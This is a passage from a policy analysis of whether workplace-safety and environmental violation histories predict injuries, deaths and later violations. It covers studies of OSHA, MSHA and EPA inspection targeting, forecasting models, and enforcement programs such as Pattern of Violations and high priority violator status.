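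The effect of inspections has also shrunk. Mendeloff and Gray (2003), in *The Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced lost-workday injuries by 15 percent in 1979–1985, 8 percent in 1987–1991 and 1 percent in 1992–1998. Another version of their model gave 22, 15 and 8 percent. They considered several explanations, including outdated standards and better safety programs, but found none satisfactory. If cited plants now improve less than before, citations should have become a better guide to which plants are dangerous.

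Inspections without a penalty were followed by more reported injuries than no inspection. The increase was about half the size of the reduction after inspections with a penalty. Mendeloff and Gray suggest that a "clean bill of health" may lead managers to relax. If so, comparing penalized plants with plants that passed their inspection would understate how much they originally differed, because the penalized plants get safer and the others get more dangerous.

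### Which mine citations precede fewer injuries

How much a site improves may also depend on what the citation is for. In a study of mines, Yorio and colleagues found that one more citation, counting all kinds together, made little difference to the next year's injuries. But the results varied much more when they grouped MSHA's standards by the part of safety management each covers.

| What the violated standard requires | Citations per mine per year, 2003–2005 | Change in next year's injuries per citation, 2003–2005 | Change in next year's injuries per citation, 2006–2010 |
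|---|---|---|---|
| A safe condition, or following an existing plan | 8.42 | −0.8% | −0.2% |
| Writing a plan to control a hazard | 0.51 | −4.5% | −4.8% |
| Checking for hazards before anyone is hurt | 1.51 | −4.4% | −5.8% |
| Investigating and correcting the causes of an incident | 0.02 | −18.5% | −10.1% |
| Reviewing whether a plan works | 0.01 | −3.5% | −0.4% |

Yorio and colleagues summarize the results as reductions in injuries from "negligible to 18%". The 18 percent figure applies only to citations under two standards, one on investigating accidents and one on following up hearing loss. At the average rate, a mine would get one of these citations every 50 years. The average mine had 0.81 injuries a year in 2003–2005, so an 18 percent reduction would prevent about one injury every seven years.

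It is also unclear whether the citation causes the reduction. A mine has to have an accident before an inspector can cite it for failing to investigate one, so mines with these citations have often had a worse year than usual. Their injuries would tend to fall afterward even without the citation. The researchers controlled for the previous year's injuries, but this may not fully remove the problem.

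The results for planning and checking are more convincing because they rest on many more citations and are similar in both periods. Yorio and colleagues suggest that mines learn from these citations how to prevent accidents, whereas a citation for an unguarded machine identifies only one fault. For example, a mine that starts inspecting its drilling areas before each job may find hazards that the MSHA inspector never saw.

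Each citation for a missing plan or skipped check was associated with 4 to 6 percent fewer injuries the next year, even though we would expect to see these violations at a badly managed mine. The model largely compares each mine with its own usual level, so the result doesn't mean that bad planning is harmless. It is more likely that mines were cited when their safety was worse than usual and then improved. A forecaster who took these citations as a sign that a mine would have more injuries than usual would have been wrong on average.

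### From minor to serious

To show escalation, researchers would need to start with sites that have had only minor violations and see which later had serious ones. Mendeloff and colleagues' study of repeat violations can't do this because it left out other-than-serious violations, requiring both the original violation and the later one to be serious, willful or repeat. The study shows that some plants keep committing serious violations, but not that minor violations come first.

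OSHA's grades are also poorly suited to the question. Inspectors in those data cited 661,745 serious violations and only 257,202 other-than-serious ones, so many plants will have had a serious violation at their first inspection. Those plants have no earlier period with only minor violations to study.

Records can also show escalation when the site has not become more dangerous. If an inspector finds a press without a guard, OSHA grades the violation as serious. If another inspector finds the same press without a guard two years later, OSHA can grade the violation as a repeat, which has a maximum penalty ten times as high.

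EPA's water rules have the same effect. Suppose a plant exceeds a monthly limit by 5 percent every month. For three months it has only minor violations, and in the fourth it qualifies for significant noncompliance, because it has exceeded the limit in four months out of six. A researcher who used minor violations to predict significant noncompliance would find a strong link, but would mostly be measuring whether minor violations continue. A better test would use the amounts plants discharge to see whether those that exceed a limit slightly are more likely to exceed it by a wide margin later. Plants report these amounts themselves, so uneven inspection would matter much less.

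Kluin and colleagues had records long enough to study escalation, but until recently the Dutch database did not grade violations by seriousness. They point out that it counted a worker drinking coffee in a room with dangerous substances the same as gross neglect that led to a devastating fire. The 36 companies that went from few violations to many may have become more dangerous, or they may just have fallen behind on paperwork.

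In DutchNews.nl's *Over half of chemical companies break safety rules* (2017), the safety professor Ira Helsloot says that many violations at Dutch chemical companies concern superfluous rules and paperwork. He also thinks that many companies with small profit margins are cutting corners and hiding it well. If he is right, a high violation count may mean little, and some of the companies that most need attention may have low counts.

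A related Dutch study tested whether violations predict accidents, rather than later violations. *Regelovertreding als voorspeller van incidenten in de chemische industrie* (rule violation as a predictor of incidents in the chemical industry; Wiering, Blokland and colleagues, 2019) used violations from the end of 2012 through 2014 to predict incidents from January 2015 through August 2017. The incidents ranged from small emissions of harmful substances to large fires with a risk of explosion. A company's sector and its number of past incidents predicted whether it would have an incident, but its history of violations did not.

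This is a more direct test of process safety than the American research on injury rates. It still doesn't prove that violations are uninformative, because companies may have fixed the problems inspectors found. The result for past incidents may partly reflect how conscientiously companies report them.

These studies give good evidence of persistence and concentration but almost none of escalation. The closest evidence comes from the small group of Dutch companies whose violations became more frequent, but nobody recorded whether those violations also became more serious.

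Minor violations could predict serious ones even if sites don't progress from one to the other. A badly run site may have both kinds all along, and an inspector may happen to find the minor ones first. A regulator deciding where to inspect next doesn't need to know which explanation is right. But it matters to a regulator who hopes that punishing minor violations early will stop a site from getting worse, because a site that already has serious violations needs a more thorough inspection.

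Mines would be a good place to look for escalation. Every working mine gets regular inspections, and most citations now fall below the S&S grade, so many mines should go through a period with only minor violations. Researchers could compare mines of the same type and size, with similar inspection hours, that had no S&S violations for two years, to see whether those with more minor citations were more likely to have an S&S violation in the third year. They would also have to allow for strict inspectors, who may both cite more minor violations and grade more violations as S&S.

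## How well violation history picks out the next serious case

Inspectors can't visit every site, so regulators want to know where the next death or explosion is most likely. Because deaths are so rare, a warning sign can be statistically linked to them and still predict poorly where the next one will happen.

Coal mines show how this works. According to Morantz and colleagues, 18 of 1,560 US coal mines had a death in the last quarter of 2010, or 1.2 percent. Suppose a regulator flags the 156 mines with the worst violation records, and these mines have three times the risk of the other 1,404. The threefold risk is an assumption, and probably a generous one, since no study has found so strong a link between minor citations and deaths. If r is the risk at an unflagged mine, then

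1,404 × r + 156 × 3r = 18

This makes r about 0.96 percent, so about 2.9 percent of the flagged mines, or 4 or 5 of the 156, have a death in the quarter. The other 13 or 14 of the 18 mines with deaths are not on the regulator's list.

A stronger flag would still be of limited use. Flagged mines would need to have nine times the risk of the others for the list to include half of the mines with deaths. Even a list that included all 18 mines with deaths would also include 138 where nobody died.

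The general formulas show which part of the problem comes from rarity. Let R be how many times riskier the flagged sites are, f the share of sites flagged, and b the base rate:

risk at a flagged site = R × b / (1 + f × (R − 1))

share of all cases at flagged sites = R × f / (1 + f × (R − 1))

The base rate appears only in the first formula. If a regulator flags a tenth of sites and those sites have three times the risk of the rest, the flag catches a quarter of the cases however common the outcome is, but the chance that a flagged site has the outcome depends on the base rate. The table applies this assumed flag to four outcomes from the last quarter of 2010.

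| Outcome | Mines that had it | Share of flagged mines that would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury, coal mines | 356 of 1,238 | 72% |
| Traumatic injury, coal mines | 240 of 1,238 | 48% |
| Death, coal mines | 18 of 1,560 | 2.9% |
| Death, mines for other minerals | 16 of 9,465 | 0.4% |

This flag would be right about most of the listed mines if used to predict injuries, but wrong about 97 percent of the coal mines if used to predict deaths. Even over a full year, only about 11 percent of the flagged coal mines would have a death if every quarter were like this one.

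The flag would still be useful for planning inspections. If inspectors chose 156 coal mines at random, they would visit about two of the 18 mines with deaths. If they chose the flagged mines instead, they would visit four or five. But someone judging a single flagged mine would learn only that its chance of a death that quarter was about 1 in 35 instead of 1 in 87.

### Forecasting injuries and deaths at mines

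Morantz and colleagues tried to improve on a simple flag. Using MSHA's records for 1983 through 2010 and Energy Department data on large coal mines, they listed about 300 measures that might predict injuries. They shortened the list with regression trees, in which a computer finds the measure and cut-off that best separate mines with many injuries from mines with few, splits the mines there, and repeats the search within each group. This left 20 to 30 measures for each forecast. The final model allowed the weight of each measure to change from quarter to quarter so that it could adapt to new laws or mining methods.

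They also had to choose between predicting injury rates and predicting numbers of injuries. Suppose one mine has 10 workers and a predicted rate of 10 injuries per 100 workers, and another has 500 workers and a predicted rate of 4. The small mine ranks first by rate because each miner there is in more danger, but the large mine ranks first by number because we would expect 20 injuries there and only one at the small mine. An agency that wants to prevent as many injuries as possible should use numbers, but it may then neglect small mines where each worker faces a higher risk.

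The researchers held back the last quarter of 2010 to test the forecasts. They compared them with a "naive" forecast, which was each mine's average over the previous four quarters. They could not compare them with MSHA's own choices of mines for extra inspections, because they had no detailed information on how the agency made those choices.

The version that ranked mines by number beat the naive forecast at picking out mines that would have an injury whenever it flagged between 75 and 1,200 coal mines, or between 104 and 7,000 other mines. Those ranges include realistic numbers of mines to flag, since MSHA made 477 extra inspections of especially hazardous mines between April 2010 and September 2012. The version that ranked mines by rate was less reliable, and for injuries it beat the naive forecast mainly when it flagged a modest number of mines.

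For deaths, the rate version did worse than the naive forecast almost throughout, and even worse than choosing mines at random. Morantz and colleagues think this was probably a statistical accident, because deaths are scarce and they tested the forecast on only one quarter. That is plausible, since about one time in seven, even a flag that picked out mines with three times the risk would catch two or fewer of 18 deaths, no more than we would expect from choosing at random. But the test is also too small to show that the forecast works.

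The number version did beat its naive forecast for deaths, but probably because it ranked large mines higher. The researchers calculated each mine's expected number by multiplying its predicted rate by its hours worked, so the two versions differed only in the hours. If the predicted rates didn't help, the advantage must have come from the hours. The naive forecast for deaths was also easy to beat. Almost no mine had a death in the previous four quarters, so a forecast based on past deaths ranks nearly all mines equally.

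The algorithm used several violation measures selected with regression trees, including S&S violations per inspection hour, the share of violations with high negligence or reckless disregard, and the rate of violations that inspectors thought unlikely to injure anyone. But each violation measure appears in only one of the six forecasts (total injuries, traumatic injuries and deaths, each for coal and for other minerals), while the mine's overall injury rate in the previous four quarters appears in four.

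This suggests that past injuries are more widely useful than past violations, but it doesn't show how much violations add. Regression trees tend to drop a measure that overlaps with one they already use, even if it predicts well by itself. To find out what violations add, the researchers would have had to run the same forecasts without violations and see how much less accurate the results were.

Morantz and colleagues concluded that deaths are too "noisy" to rely on for choosing mines, and suggested predicting traumatic injuries instead, which are more common. This would help prevent deaths only if the mines with many traumatic injuries are also the ones where miners die, which they left as a question for later research. The mine studies by Yorio and colleagues give only modest support for that link, because most types of injury predicted deaths weakly once the models included hours worked.

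### Forecasting injuries at OSHA workplaces

OSHA inspects under 1 percent of workplaces a year, so it has more to gain than MSHA from choosing well which ones to inspect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied an OSHA program that chose some of its inspections at random. The random selection let them measure the effect of inspections without the usual bias from inspectors visiting worse workplaces.

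The program, called Site-Specific Targeting, ran from 1999 to 2014. OSHA surveyed workplaces with at least 40 employees in hazardous industries and listed those with the highest injury rates. The data were two years old when OSHA used them. For example, the main list for 2008 included workplaces that in 2006 had at least 11 injuries per 100 workers that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer, or at least 9 per 100 that led to time off. If an OSHA office could not inspect its whole list, software randomly chose which workplaces to inspect.

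The researchers compared 6,977 cases in which the software picked a workplace with 9,164 in which it did not. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. They counted an injury as serious if it kept the worker off the job for at least a day. Most of these injuries are far less severe than a death or an explosion.

They then estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by sending the same number of inspectors elsewhere. Conversable Economist (2024), an economics blog, quotes the results for three alternatives:

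| How OSHA would choose workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual program |
|---|---|
| Most injuries in the past | 1.9 times as many |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest benefit from an inspection, as estimated by machine learning | 2.2 times as many |

The simple rule gets about three quarters of the possible gain. It used four years of injuries, while OSHA used only one, so a normally safe plant could get onto OSHA's list after an unlucky year. The new rules also target the number of injuries, or the number an inspection would prevent, while OSHA ranked workplaces by injury rate. Targeting numbers favors large workplaces, as it does at mines, because the same percentage improvement prevents more injuries there.

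The last two rows differ in principle, because one workplace can have many injuries that no inspector could prevent while another has fewer but responds well to a visit. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) argues that OSHA should care about the second kind. The distinction made little difference in practice, since the figures in the two rows, 2.1 and 2.2, are nearly the same. The article puts the best case at 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade, worth roughly $850 million at its estimate of about $53,500 per injury.

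These figures come from a calculation, not a trial of the new rules, but the researchers checked it in several ways. In one check, in the online appendix, Johnson and colleagues built their forecasts only from 2001–2006 data, which OSHA would have had at the time, and applied them to 2007–2010. At the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries, being picked for inspection prevented about 0.8 serious injuries a year, compared with an average of about 0.2 across the whole randomized sample. The 0.8 estimate is imprecise.

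Another worry is that a new rule would change how employers behave when OSHA doesn't visit them. Workplaces just above the cut-off for the main list were about 31 percentage points more likely than those just below it to be inspected that year or the next. Among workplaces that OSHA did not pick, those just above the cut-off had no fewer injuries the following year than those just below it. This isn't surprising, because OSHA did not tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived.

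The results don't extend to every industry. More than half of the randomized cases were in manufacturing and about a tenth were nursing homes. Only four were in construction, where falls and other sudden accidents kill many workers.

### What past violations add

The study by Johnson and colleagues cannot show how much a workplace's violations would improve a forecast based on its injury record, because its forecasts did not use them. The predictors, all listed in the appendix, include several years of injury rates, working hours, employment, industry, location, the age of the workplace and a score for how promptly it pays its bills. The only predictors about the workplace's own compliance are whether OSHA had ever inspected it and whether a complaint had led to an inspection in the past three years. The model also used average OSHA penalties in the industry, but not the number or severity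 of the workplace's own citations.

The forecasts did well without them, accounting for 68 percent of the variation in later serious injuries among workplaces that the software had not picked. Workplace size probably explains much of this, so the high percentage doesn't mean that the model can distinguish a well-run plant from a badly run one with the same number of workers.

The model's forecasts could also have been more accurate. These workplaces averaged about 4.6 serious injuries a year, and the typical error was 3.8. By a rough calculation, even a perfect forecast would be off by about 2 for a single year because of chance, and by less for an average over several years. Something missing from the model must therefore affect injuries. It could be the quality of management, which citations might reveal, but it could also be a new machine, a change of products or a sudden cut in staff.

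In their Dutch chemical study, Wiering and colleagues came closer to testing what violations add to a forecast, and found that violations did not predict incidents. The test missing for OSHA would be to make the same forecast with and without each workplace's citations and compare the errors on later years. Both versions would need to include inspection hours.

Violation history could be more useful where employers conceal injuries. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* describes a University of Pennsylvania project that looked for better warning signs. According to the paper, targeting by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many firms that comply fully despite a high rate. It also misses dangerous firms that report few injuries or have been lucky so far.

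The project compared OSHA's findings with EPA's records for the same sites. On average, OSHA penalties were more than five times as high at sites that had broken EPA's rules most or all of the time as at sites EPA had never inspected. The Center for Progressive Reform also reports that penalties rose steadily from sites that complied with EPA's rules to sites that sometimes broke them to sites that usually did.

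This is some of the best evidence that neglect in one area goes with neglect in another, because different inspectors enforced different rules. It fits the view that violations reveal weak management. But comparing inspected sites with uninspected ones partly means comparing large industrial plants with small, simple ones, and OSHA reduces penalties for small employers. The steady rise among the sites EPA inspected is more persuasive, though size could still explain some of it. The outcome was a penalty for breaking rules, so the result doesn't show that anyone was more likely to die at sites with bad environmental records.

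### Forecasting violations of environmental rules

Most forecasts for EPA rely heavily on violation history, and most are designed to predict another violation. Violations are much easier to predict than deaths because they are so common. *Innovations for environmental compliance*, a 2020 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), notes that 60 to 75 percent of the almost 7,000 facilities that count as major under the Clean Water Act had reported breaking federal law over the previous eight years. If 60 percent of facilities have a violation, flagging facilities at random will be right 60 percent of the time.

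In a 2018 study of more than 300,000 facilities under the Clean Water Act, Hino, Benami and Brooks used past violations and facts about each facility to predict which ones would fail an inspection. They estimated that sending inspectors to the riskiest facilities, with no restrictions, would uncover more than seven times as many violations. The estimate fell to about twice as many when every facility had to keep some minimum chance of an inspection and each state had to stay within its own inspection budget.

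The drop from seven times to double is a reason for caution about results from unrestricted models. A regulator that never visited low-scoring facilities would give them less reason to comply and would get no new evidence on whether their scores were right. Both figures are also estimates from past records, so they assume that inspectors would have found what the model predicted at facilities they had not visited.

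Economists at the University of Chicago tested this assumption in the field for hazardous waste. They used 15 years of data to build a model that predicted whether an inspection would find a severe violation. Its tens of thousands of variables included a facility's location, industry, and record under waste rules and other laws such as the Clean Air Act. EPA staff and the model then each chose sites from the large quantity generators, the facilities that produce the most hazardous waste.

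Greenstone (2018) presented preliminary results in *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting*: inspectors found severe violations at 22 percent of the sites that EPA chose and 40 percent of those that a predictive model chose. A later summary, *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, gives the improvement as 79 percent, while the UChicago Energy & Environment Lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning* gives it as 82 percent. According to the lab, EPA now uses the model to help choose sites for hazardous-waste inspections nationwide.

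The field test is much stronger evidence than a test on old records. Only about 2 percent of sites had the inspection data that the model needed, and inspectors had not chosen those sites at random, so it was unclear beforehand whether the model's predictions would hold elsewhere. The improvement in the field was larger than the 46 percent that the researchers had estimated from past data, possibly because past data can test a model only on sites that inspectors had already chosen, while in the field the model could select sites they had overlooked.

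Even so, inspectors found no severe violation at 60 percent of the sites that the model chose. Greenstone also calculated that EPA could have found 214 more severe violators in fiscal 2017 if the model had chosen all of its roughly 1,190 inspections. This assumes that the model would keep its 40 percent success rate. But filling the whole schedule would require inspecting sites that the model ranks as less risky, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

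The published results don't separate the predictive value of past violations from the value of the other variables, and they don't measure harm. If inspectors using a forecast found twice as many severe violations, they would prevent few chemical releases if most of those violations concerned records and storage paperwork, but could prevent many if they concerned leaking tanks. To find out, researchers would need to compare later releases, fires and injuries at the sites each side chose. That would take far more sites, because such events are much rarer than violations.

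A newer project may come closer to measuring harm. *The Robot Made Me Do It*, a 2026 proposal to J-PAL, a center that supports randomized trials, would give Clean Air Act inspectors access to a model's risk scores in stages. The researchers estimate that the model could almost double the rate at which inspectors detect violations. They plan to use satellite data to see whether the air also gets cleaner, and to survey inspectors on whether they trust the scores.

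### Sites with no record, or an old one

Violation history has a gap at sites that nobody has inspected. According to Borst (*Watchdog*, April 2026), EPA's inspector general found that a fifth of large hazardous-waste generators went uninspected from 2020 to 2024.

*Predicting Environmental Waste Violations for Large Quantity Generators in New York* (Gervet, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020), a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, shows how this can distort a forecast. The strongest predictors of another violation were the numbers of inspections and violations in the past five years. The 3 percent of facilities that the best model ranked highest averaged 2.59 violations in five years, compared with 0.05 at the rest.

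Most of that difference came from inspection effort. The top group had 2.61 inspections per facility, about 25 times the 0.10 at the others. The top group had 0.99 violations per inspection, about twice the 0.46 for the rest. A twofold difference may still be a useful warning sign, but it is far smaller than the difference in raw counts.

The researchers could also check their predictions only at facilities that inspectors had visited. About half of the inspected large generators had a violation in a typical year, but inspectors reached only about 3 percent of large generators annually. If the others had violations just as often, inspectors following the model would mostly return to places they already knew. Gervet and colleagues recommended inspecting some facilities that had not been visited, to improve later forecasts. EPA had done something similar in the early 2000s, inspecting random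 samples to measure compliance. One such survey, according to SIEPR, found that 61 percent of the municipalities with combined storm and waste sewers lacked adequate minimum controls on overflows.

The choice of which sites to include also affects the results. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) studied an EPA effort to reduce Clean Water Act violations in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*. According to the summary of their findings in *Automated Call for Action* (2026), the effort's initial scope left out facilities in denser areas with larger minority populations. Changing what the model predicted also modestly shifted attention from some communities to others.

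Complaints could fill some of the gaps, but people don't complain equally everywhere. *Automated Call for Action* cites national data from China in which inspectors could not verify about a quarter of environmental complaints, and the number of complaints varied with local income and internet access. The paper therefore treats complaints as background information, not as proof of a violation.

A site's record can also be out of date. Chicago began using a machine-learning forecast to schedule restaurant inspections in 2015, and its pilot was reported to be a success. But a restaurant that passes in July and has rats by September still has a clean inspection history. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) proposes a score that gives old inspections less weight and rises as soon as customers post reviews that mention hazards. Restaurants that passed their last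 inspection and were later closed for vermin are the hard cases for such a system, because violation history alone does not predict the closures.

Overdue repairs, failed alarms and near misses could show that a factory or mine has become dangerous since its last inspection, as the ice on the pipes did at Longford. Much of this information stays inside the company, so a regulator that relies on citations may not see it until after an accident.

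## How regulators use violation history, and with what results

A regulator can use a site's violation history to decide where it expects harm and send inspectors there. It can also use that history to deter violations by penalizing each new one more heavily than the last, which can work even if past violations don't help predict harm.

Suppose every plant in an industry has the same leak, which costs $6,000 a year to control, and inspectors always notice it. If the fine is $4,000 a year, every plant will pay the fine and keep leaking. If the fine is $1,000 the first year and $10,000 every year after that, every plant will pay once and then control the leak. The regulator collects less money, and the plants pollute less. The plants are identical, so a past violation gives no information about which of them is most dangerous.

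Threatening firms with tougher enforcement if they have past violations works only if they know about the threat and expect the agency to carry it out. An agency can use the same records to predict future violations without telling firms. If the threat works, the records become less useful for prediction, because the firms with violations have the most reason to improve.

### OSHA's treatment of repeat offenders

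OSHA uses violation history mostly to deter future violations. Its maximum fine for a repeat violation is ten times the maximum for a serious one. In July 2025 it also raised its fine reduction for a clean history to 20 percent and extended it to employers it had never inspected. That extension makes little sense as a prediction, since those employers may have any number of undetected violations. It is easier to defend as a deterrent, because a lower first fine lets OSHA increase the fine more sharply for a second violation.

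The strongest measures fall on employers in OSHA's *Severe Violator Enforcement Program (SVEP)*. An employer enters the program if an inspection has any of these results:

- After a death, or an accident that put at least three employees in the hospital, OSHA finds a willful or repeat violation or a failure to abate. It must stem from a serious violation directly related to the accident.
- In any other inspection, OSHA finds at least two willful or repeat violations or failures to abate, all involving high-gravity serious violations.
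- OSHA cites the employer separately for each instance of a violation, which it does only in egregious cases.

OSHA then lists the employer in a public log and must inspect it again. The Department of Labor, which expanded the program in 2022, set that inspection for one to two years after the final order. OSHA can also refer the case to its offices across the country, seek a company-wide agreement, or go to federal court.

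An employer can leave OSHA's Severe Violator Enforcement Program three years after the agency accepts proof that the hazards have been fixed. By then the employer must have paid its penalties, met the terms of any settlement, had a follow-up inspection and received no new serious citations for related hazards. The wait falls to two years if the employer sets up a safety management system and an independent expert verifies it.

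Minor violations can put an employer in the program only in egregious cases. Serious violations of low or moderate gravity can do so only in egregious cases or after a death or an accident that hospitalized several employees. The program therefore relies little on the idea that less serious violations predict more serious ones.

The program's effect is easy to overestimate because employers enter after an unusually bad inspection, and many would do better at the next one anyway. Those that leave have also necessarily improved, because OSHA keeps the others in. A fairer evaluation would compare employers that barely qualified with employers that barely missed qualifying, such as those with one high-gravity repeat violation instead of two.

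Some violators also risk losing business. GAO's *Occupational Safety and Health* (1996) identified 261 federal contractors with worksites where OSHA had proposed penalties of at least $15,000, in inspections it closed in fiscal 1994. The final penalties came to $10.9 million, while these companies received $38 billion in federal contracts that year. Losing even a small contract could cost such a company more than any fine, and GAO suggested that OSHA share its records with the agencies that award contracts. But GAO warned that violations at one site don't show that a whole company is unsafe. Some of the 261 contractors had other sites in an OSHA program for exemplary workplaces.

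### Targeting by injury rate

OSHA uses injuries instead of violations to forecast which workplaces are dangerous. Before 1999 it did planned inspections in industries with high injury rates, but many of the workplaces it visited were fairly safe. It then began Site-Specific Targeting, the program Johnson and colleagues studied.

In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2017) note that OSHA inspected only about 20 percent of the workplaces on its main lists, and not always those with the highest injury rates. They compared workplaces just above the cut-off for the main list with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical, except that OSHA inspected more of the first group.

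Li and Singleton estimated that an inspection prevented 1.6 injuries per 100 workers, or about 20 percent of injuries. This is higher than most estimates, including the 9 percent that Johnson and colleagues found when OSHA chose workplaces at random. It is also not robust, because the effect was small and statistically insignificant when Li and Singleton used only the injury data collected in 2007.

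Adam Finkel, who directed OSHA's health standards programs from 1995 to 2000, thinks injury rates are the wrong signal for the agency to watch. He worked on the University of Pennsylvania project that compared OSHA's findings with EPA's records, and wrote about it for the Center for Progressive Reform. He says injury rates flag compliant firms, which he calls "sheep in wolves' clothing", and miss dangerous ones, which he calls the true wolves. He proposed using environmental violations, financial trouble and violations of wage laws as warning signs. He also planned to check whether the deaths OSHA investigated in 2010–2012 happened at firms it could have inspected in 2008–2009 but didn't.

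Finkel is right that an employer can keep itself off the list by hiding its injuries. His complaint about inspecting firms that follow the rules is weaker. A firm can follow every rule and still injure many people, because OSHA has no standard for some common causes of injury, such as lifting. If an inspection leads such a firm to take more care, the visit was worthwhile even without a citation.

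The version of the program that OSHA issued in May 2025 still starts from employers' injury reports, but it partly addresses hidden injuries. It also covers workplaces whose injury rates are rising, workplaces that failed to file reports, and a random sample of those that reported low rates. The random sample should help OSHA estimate how many low rates are false.

### MSHA's pattern of violations

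Mine operators face a harsher threat than a fine. If MSHA finds that a mine has a pattern of S&S violations, it can stop work in part of the mine each time an inspector finds another one. MSHA's *Pattern of Violations (POV)* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. At least once a year, MSHA compares each mine's record for the past 12 months with two sets of criteria.
2. If a mine meets every criterion in either set, MSHA considers whether to issue a notice. It may postpone or drop the notice if the operator is effectively carrying out an approved plan to reduce violations.
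3. If MSHA goes ahead, its district manager sends the operator a notice with the reasons and gives the miners' representative a copy.
4. If an inspector finds any S&S violation in the next 90 days, MSHA orders miners out of the affected area until the operator fixes it.
5. Every later S&S violation brings another such order.
6. The notice ends when MSHA has gone 90 days without issuing an order, or has inspected the whole mine and found no S&S violations.

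| Record over 12 months | Criteria based mainly on rates | Criteria based on totals |
|---|---|---|
| S&S violations | At least 50 | At least 100 |
| Rate or negligence | At least 8 S&S violations per 100 inspection hours, or high negligence or reckless disregard in at least 25% of them | None |
| Elevated citations and orders | At least 0.5 per 100 inspection hours | At least 40 |
| Severity of injuries | Worse than the figure for all mines of the same type | None |

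MSHA issues elevated citations and orders, its stronger measures, for imminent dangers, untrained miners, violations an operator has left unfixed, and violations that show an unwarrantable failure to comply.

These thresholds are very high. MSHA's totals for fiscal 2025 work out to about 1.2 S&S violations per mine, so the minimum of 50 is roughly 40 times the average. A small mine could be very badly run and never reach it. The rates adjust for inspection effort, but the minimum of 50 and the criteria based on totals do not.

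The procedure is better suited to deterrence than to forecasting. MSHA publishes the criteria and gives operators an online tool, updated monthly, to check how close they are to meeting them. An operator that is close knows what it has to change and what will happen if it doesn't. The regulation was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Pattern criteria*.

In MSHA's second screening of 2024, which covered the 12 months to November 30, no mine met the criteria. According to the Department of Labor, this had not happened since 2021. Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Releases Second 2024 Pattern of Violations Screening to Protect Miners* (2025) attributes the result to better compliance and safety. That may be true, and an effective threat of sanctions would produce the same result. But operators could also have concentrated on staying below the thresholds, and inspectors now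 grade far fewer violations as S&S than in the 1980s.

### Upper Big Branch

On April 5, 2010, methane ignited in Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. Coal dust spread the explosion through the mine, and 29 miners died. In 2009, MSHA had issued 515 citations and orders there, including 48 orders that removed miners from part of the mine. Those 48 orders exceed the threshold of 40 elevated citations and orders in the current criteria based on totals.

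MSHA already had the power to declare a pattern of violations, but its procedure at the time began with a warning. It warned Upper Big Branch in 2007, and the mine reduced its violations enough to avoid a pattern notice. In 2009 a computer error left some of the mine's citations out of the screening, so MSHA did not warn it again. MSHA also counted only final citations, and operators could keep a citation from becoming final for years by contesting it.

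These problems went beyond one mine. Congress had created the power in 1977, yet no mine had ever been on pattern status when MSHA announced new criteria later in 2010, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA issues new POV criteria*. Operators therefore had little reason to fear it. The Department of Labor called the program broken in the title of its own announcement, *MSHA takes steps to overhaul broken pattern of violations program*.

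In 2013 MSHA abolished the warning notice and stopped waiting for citations to become final before acting. According to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, MSHA thought its old rules had too many steps, which delayed action against chronic violators. Operators now have to monitor their own violation records. The mine's improvement after the 2007 warning suggests that the threat had some effect, but the improvement didn't last.

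The Upper Big Branch explosion can't by itself establish that violations predict disasters, though people often cite it as proof. People looked up the mine's record because it exploded, and nobody looks as closely at heavily cited mines that had no disaster. Upper Big Branch was also a large underground coal mine with explosive gas. Such mines get many hours of inspection, which produce many citations, and they have an explosion risk that gravel pits don't. If a third of similar mines had records as bad, a random explosion among them would hit a mine with such a record one time in three.

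The types of violation are better evidence than the total number. Inspectors had repeatedly cited Upper Big Branch over its ventilation, which is supposed to clear methane, and over accumulations of coal dust. The explosion involved the same hazards. This fits the idea that small failures predict large ones when both involve the same hazard, though a proper test would need to include other gassy mines that had similar citations and no explosion.

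### High priority violators under the Clean Air Act

Under EPA's air program, a plant that breaks a rule is classed as a violator, and one with a particularly bad or repeated violation can become a high priority violator. A high priority violator faces more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for fixing every outstanding violation, and it can't leave that status until it has fixed them all.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) describes a Texas oil refinery that had only low-level violations until 2011, when someone closed a valve that should have been open and a pipeline leaked benzene and other chemicals. The refinery became a high priority violator. When it had another low-level release in 2012, much like its earlier ones, the fine was double what it would otherwise have been. After more releases, the refinery made two investments in pollution control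 and monitoring, and it returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

The researchers estimated the general effect of escalation using records of 107,705 plants in seven highly polluting sectors, from 2007 through the third quarter of 2013. About 88 percent stayed in compliance throughout, and 4 percent were high priority violators at some point.

They built a model in which a plant out of compliance decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control. Its regulatory costs in a quarter are

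cost = a × inspection + b × violation + c × fine + d × high priority status

A plant invests when it expects to save more in future costs than the investment costs. The researchers observed when plants invested and looked for the mix of plant types that best reproduced those decisions. Each type had its own values of a, b, c and d and its own cost of investing. For the most common type, an investment was as costly as a $450,000 fine, an inspection as costly as a $37,400 fine, and a quarter in high priority status as costly as a $5,600 fine.

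Blundell and colleagues then changed the fines in the model and calculated how plants would respond. The figures are averages over all plants, including those in compliance.

| Fines | Plants in high priority status | Fines per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | 1.4% | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Same for all violators, total fines unchanged | 30.8% | $320 | $4.04 million |
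| Same for all violators, pollution unchanged | 2.8% | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| Doubled for high priority violators | 1.0% | $360 | $1.48 million |

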